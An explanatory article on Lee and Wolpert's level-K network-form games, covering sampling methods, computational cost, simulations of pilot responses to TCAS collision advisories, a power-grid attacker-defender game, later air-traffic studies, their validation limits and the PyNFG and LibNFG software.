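A lazy worker never prefers to attend, because even a guaranteed job wouldn't make attending worthwhile. Lazy workers therefore attend only when all five candidates are "attend", which happens with probability 0.031.

A level-2 employer now has something to learn from a degree. A graduate is hard-working with probability

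$$\frac{0.3\times 0.21}{0.3\times 0.21+0.7\times 0.031}\approx 0.74,$$

and hiring one is worth about 1.72. The employer should hire graduates, so a level-3 worker who is hard-working should attend university. With perfect calculation at level 1, the theory had nothing to say about graduates. With imperfect calculation, it leads to the equilibrium in which hard-working workers get jobs.

This resembles a trembling-hand model, but the analyst does not have to assume how often each type errs. A degree lowers a hard-working worker's utility by only 1, so these workers attend by mistake almost seven times as often as lazy ones. The equilibrium in which nobody attends fails once that ratio exceeds 14/9.

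### Reusing samples

A player who draws separate samples to evaluate each candidate action can choose an obviously worse one. In Lee and Wolpert's example, Bob and Nature each pick a number at the same time, and Bob's utility is his number minus Nature's, so a higher number is always better for him. But suppose he compares 3 with 5, and Nature's sampled numbers average −1 when he considers 3 and 2 when he considers 5. He then estimates a utility of 4 for picking 3 and a utility of 3 for picking 5, so he picks 3.

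The remedy is to use the same sampled numbers for both candidates. Nature's average then cancels from the comparison, and 5 always comes out ahead by exactly 2. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. It works because

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_1-\hat u_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_1)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat u_1,\hat u_2),$$

and sharing samples usually makes the covariance positive. In Bob's case it removes all the variance.

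In a larger network, a player can reuse the sampled values of every node that the action cannot affect. In Lee and Wolpert's "d-relaxed" strategies, the player samples those nodes once, then resamples only the decision's "successors" for each candidate action. Lee and Wolpert don't define "successors", but the method is valid only if the term means all of the decision's descendants, not just its children, because only non-descendants are sure to be independent of the decision given its parents.

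Resampling only the children could give wrong results in a version of the hiring game with a node for the firm's profit, which depends on Type and Hiring. Hiring is a child of Attendance, and profit is a grandchild. A worker who cared about the firm would draw a new hiring decision for each candidate move but keep the old profit, and so could pair a rejection with the profit from a hire. In the pilots' game, a pilot's move affects only the encounter's outcome, so both readings give the same result.

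### When the observed context is rare

The algorithm needs samples that match what the player has observed. The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws from the whole network and discards the rest. In the hiring example above, fewer than 9% of level-1 workers attend university, so an employer facing a graduate would need about 12 draws for each sample kept. If the observation is a continuous quantity such as an altitude, the probability of an exact match is zero.

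Likelihood weighting avoids discarding samples. The player fixes the observed values, samples the nodes that don't descend from the decision, and gives each sample a weight equal to the probability of the observation in that scenario:

$$w^{(k)}=\prod_{V\in \mathbf{Pa}_D}P^K\big(v\mid \mathbf{pa}_V^{(k)}\big),\qquad \tilde u(d)=\frac{1}{M'}\sum_{k=1}^{M'}w^{(k)}\,u_i\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $P^K$ uses the chance tables and the other players' level K−1 rules. The weighted average estimates the expected utility factor, which ranks the actions in the same order as their conditional expected utilities.

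An employer who meets a graduate could sample ten workers from the original population, weighting each hard-working one by 0.21 and each lazy one by 0.031. If the sample has three hard-working and seven lazy workers, the average weighted payoff is 0.146 for hiring and 0 for rejecting. Hiring looks better whenever the sample includes at least one hard-working worker, so the employer misjudges a graduate only if all ten are lazy, which has a probability of about 3%.

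However, the employer can use those weights only because the worker's probabilities are simple enough to calculate directly. In general, the algorithm defines a player's rule by a procedure for drawing actions, which doesn't provide the probability of each action. If a player observes somebody else's decision, the analyst may have to run that procedure many times to estimate the weight. This problem doesn't arise in the pilots' game because pilots see instruments and positions, which are chance nodes, and not each other's decisions.

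### The cost of anticipating others

To predict the others, a level-K player has to work through their reasoning at level K−1, which requires level K−2, and so on down to level 1. If all $N$ players are at level K, Lee and Wolpert count

$$N\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(N-1)^j$$

runs of the algorithm, which grows as $N^K$. This gives 21 runs for three players at level 3. Fifty players need 2,500 runs at level 2 and 122,550 at level 3.

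That count assumes a single run of reasoning for each opponent, but a player who draws $M'$ scenarios must compute each opponent's move separately in every scenario. With two pilots at level 2 and $M'=10$, the total is 2 × (1 + 10) = 22 runs instead of 4. If each of five candidates had its own ten scenarios instead of reusing the same samples, the total would be 2 × (1 + 50) = 102. For fixed $M'$ and K, the work still grows with the number of players as order $N^K$, but each extra level also multiplies it by about $M'$.

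### Pilots and collision advisories

Lee and Wolpert applied the method to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or level off. Its designers assumed that a pilot would wait five seconds and then carry out the manoeuvre precisely, accelerating at a quarter of the force of gravity. To show that real pilots often respond differently, Lee and Wolpert cite Lincoln Laboratory's monitoring of the Boston area, which Kuchar and Drumm describe in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). Pilots fully obeyed only 13% of the instructions. In 64% of cases they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 23% they moved in the opposite direction. Some of the last group may have been flying by sight under rules that permitted it.

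Pilots told the researchers that they consider an advisory along with their instruments and what they can see. A pilot who thinks a collision is unlikely may reasonably stay on course, since a manoeuvre takes effort and fuel. Lee and Wolpert conclude that designers shouldn't judge an alarm by its false-alarm rate alone. Frequent false alarms are harmful when they lead pilots, given what they want, to ignore real ones.

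In the network for two aircraft, a node $S$ holds the true positions and speeds. Each pilot $i$ has a noisy view of them, $W_i$, and the aircraft's sensors have another, from which a simplified version of TCAS computes the advisory $T_i$. The pilot sees $W_i$ and $T_i$ and chooses a vertical speed $a_i$ between −50 and 50 feet per second. A simulator then computes the outcome from the true state and both pilots' choices. The pilot's utility is

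$$u_i=\beta_1\log(r+\epsilon)-\beta_2\,|a_i-v|-\beta_3\,|a_i-T_i|.$$

Here $r$ is the smallest distance between the two aircraft, $v$ is the pilot's vertical speed before the manoeuvre, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights satisfy $\beta_1>\beta_2>\beta_3$, so avoiding a collision matters most, then staying on course, then obeying the advisory. The logarithm makes losing a foot of separation matter more when the aircraft are close.

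All the pilots are at level 2, with $M=5$ and $M'=10$. Candidate moves come from a uniform distribution, and level-0 pilots choose speeds scattered around the advisory with a standard deviation of 20 feet per second. Lee and Wolpert set these parameters by hand. They chose the form of the utility after interviewing pilots but did not fit its weights to data.

Even likelihood weighting was too inefficient here, because most samples got a weight of zero. TCAS follows fixed rules, so a sampled scenario has zero weight unless it produces the observed advisory. Lee and Wolpert therefore sampled scenarios close to the simulation's true state and adjusted the weights to compensate. This keeps the estimate correct on average, but it may make the simulated pilots too well informed. The pilots observe horizontal position with a standard error of 100 feet, while the sampled positions lie within about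 5 feet of the truth. Ten such samples can't represent the range of situations that a real pilot would have to consider.

### What the aircraft simulations found

Each simulated encounter begins 40 to 60 seconds before a potential collision. A pilot chooses one manoeuvre on receiving the first advisory, and the aircraft begins it five seconds later. Lee and Wolpert discard encounters in which TCAS would revise its advice, because pilots may react differently to a second, conflicting instruction. They measure safety by the closest distance between the aircraft, which counts as zero if they come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Each result is an average over 1,800 encounters.

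Separation fell as either the pilots' observations or the TCAS sensors became noisier, but it fell faster with noise in the pilots' observations. In this model, a better view of the surroundings would therefore increase separation more than an equal proportional improvement in the sensors. Separation rose when pilots cared more about avoiding a collision or less about staying on course. It also rose with $M$ and $M'$, as expected if these measure rationality.

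Larger safety buffers in the TCAS logic also increased separation. This doesn't show that larger buffers are better overall, because they would trigger more alarms, and the safety measure doesn't include the drawbacks of unnecessary manoeuvres.

Lee and Wolpert also tested horizontal advisories, which TCAS doesn't issue because its horizontal measurements are too noisy. They assumed that better tracking had solved this problem and that pilots knew which aircraft would receive its advisory first. The first aircraft was always told to keep its heading. For the second, the program simulated the rest of the encounter under five options, from a hard left to a hard right, and recommended the one with the greatest expected separation. Average separation was higher than when both aircraft were told to keep their headings, and the whole distribution shifted upwards. Because keeping the heading was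 one of the five options, the search could do worse on average only through sampling error. The test shows how to evaluate a new system before building it, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit would be in real airspace.

An earlier paper by Lee and Wolpert models three aircraft with much the same method, which it calls "Level-k Best-of-M", and reports the same patterns. Both papers present the results as a demonstration and recommend a further study with experimental data.

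### Games that repeat over time

The pilots choose only once, but many people have to respond to one another repeatedly, and writing out every decision separately soon takes a lot of computation. A game with two players and 100 time steps has 200 decisions, so treating each as a separate player at level 2 would take 200² = 40,000 runs, even by Lee and Wolpert's lower count.

Lee and colleagues instead have each player choose a single policy at the start, which maps the player's observations and memory to an action at every step. A level-K player assumes that its opponents follow level K−1 policies and treats them as part of the environment, so finding a good policy becomes a standard problem in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error. In their power-grid game, a neural network learns to estimate the long-run reward for each action.

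The defender can adjust the voltage at the start of a power line in steps of 2%, and an attacker controls a generator near the end. The attacker scores whenever the voltage at a point between them is more than 5% from normal. At level 0, the defender moves the average voltage towards normal. The level-0 attacker gradually shifts the generator's output in one direction, lets the defender compensate, and then suddenly reverses the output.

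A level-1 defender learns not to compensate for every small change, accepting a slightly worse voltage now to avoid a large disturbance later. A level-1 attacker learns to exploit the level-0 defender's adjustments. With a generator of moderate size, the attacker can move the voltage by only about 4% on its own. Timing its changes to coincide with the defender's adds another 2%, which is enough to cross the limit. A level-2 defender counters this by adjusting in the opposite rhythm. Training the attacker to level 2 did not visibly improve on level 1.

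Lee and colleagues consider the model best suited to short, unfamiliar encounters. In longer ones, people would notice how their opponents behave and revise their beliefs, so their behaviour should move closer to an equilibrium. The simulated defenders also train against an attacker from the start, whereas a real operator may not realise that anyone is attacking.

### Busier skies

Later studies used the method to examine proposed changes to air traffic control. Yildiz, Lee and Brat (2012), in *Using Game Theoretic Models to Predict Pilot Behavior*, modelled two pilots who learn of each other through a data link while approaching the same airport. Each wants to land first, but the controller diverts an aircraft unless it is expected to arrive more than two minutes ahead of the other or more than four minutes behind it. In the model, raising the speed limit at the point where their routes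 merge from 250 to 300 knots reduced the number of diverted aircraft from 211 to 135. The researchers suggest that pilots used the extra freedom to keep their arrival times apart. They assumed the weights in the pilots' utilities, so the 36% drop is a prediction, not a measured effect.

For scenarios with more aircraft and repeated decisions, researchers used the reinforcement-learning version. *Predicting Pilot Behavior in Medium Scale Scenarios Using Game Theory*, by Yildiz, Agogino and Brat, simulated 50 aircraft on a grid. Level-0 pilots fly straight ahead on routes spaced so that no two aircraft meet. Replacing them with level-1 pilots, who navigate for themselves, caused violations of the required separation, and each additional replacement tended to cause more violations than the last. A likely reason is that level-1 pilots assume everyone else flies straight, which is true when only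 one pilot has been replaced but becomes less accurate with each further replacement. Violations also increased when pilots could check only three nearby grid points instead of eight.

In another experiment, 10% of pilots were at level 0, 60% at level 1 and 30% at level 2, a mixture based loosely on laboratory findings about people's reasoning. As the number of aircraft rose from 10 to 80, average deviations from the planned routes grew roughly in proportion, but separation violations grew almost with the square of the number of aircraft. Much of that increase could come from the number of pairs of aircraft, which rose from 45 to 3,160, so the result alone is weak evidence about how pilots reason.

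In *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Musavi (2017) added an unmanned aircraft to 180 manned ones in an area of 600 by 300 kilometres. The starting positions, speeds and headings came from real flights over Colorado, but Musavi moved aircraft from different altitudes to a single altitude to represent heavier future traffic. The unmanned aircraft follows an automatic avoidance program, while the pilots of the manned aircraft use level-0, level-1 or level-2 policies. A three-dimensional version also lets pilots move up a level, to level 2 at most, when they detect a conflict.

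### Comparing the predictions with real behaviour

Musavi's thesis also contains the closest comparison with real flying. It recreates five encounters from a Lincoln Laboratory model that was built and validated with radar data. The pilots' manoeuvres were similar in the two models in all five encounters. In one, the aircraft came closest after about 40 seconds in the laboratory's model and 42 seconds in Musavi's, and the minimum distances differed by about 0.05 nautical miles.

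This evidence is encouraging but limited. The comparison is with another model's trajectories, not directly with recorded flights, and Musavi selected encounters in which neither aircraft changed altitude or speed to avoid the other. The analyst can also set each pilot's level separately, which makes a match easier; in the encounter just described, one pilot is at level 1 and the other at level 0. A stricter test would fix the levels and utility weights using one set of encounters, then use them to predict another set.

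Musavi also cites laboratory games as support for level-K reasoning. Those experiments make the general approach plausible, but they can't show that the chosen utility weights describe pilots, or that pilots consider five options and ten scenarios. Lee and colleagues say that perhaps the most important next step is to fit their model to human data. They suggest collecting the data through an online version of the power-grid game, because experiments with professional operators would be too expensive at the required scale.

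Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, model pilots' responses with a Bayesian network instead of a game. They warn that simulations that treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk of collision in some of them. Using an ordinary chance node for the pilot's response avoids having to guess the pilot's utility. But the node's table describes how pilots respond to a particular alarm, and they may respond differently if engineers redesign the alarm. Lee and Wolpert's approach can predict the new response if the utilities and the model of reasoning are right.

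### Software

Bono, Grana and Xie wrote PyNFG, a free, open-source Python package for building and solving network-form games. It relies on common scientific libraries and two more for drawing the graphs.

Bono released version 0.1.2 of PyNFG, marked as a beta, on 1 August 2013, and it was still the latest version on the Python Package Index in October 2026. PyNFG therefore appears to be unmaintained, and its code will probably need adapting to current versions of Python and its libraries. NASA also produced a C++ library, LibNFG. According to Yildiz, Lee and Brat, it lets users specify the graph, the behaviour of each node and the utilities, then estimate the players' behaviour by sampling. NASA's *Network-Form Game Software Library (libnfg)* page lists it as open source.
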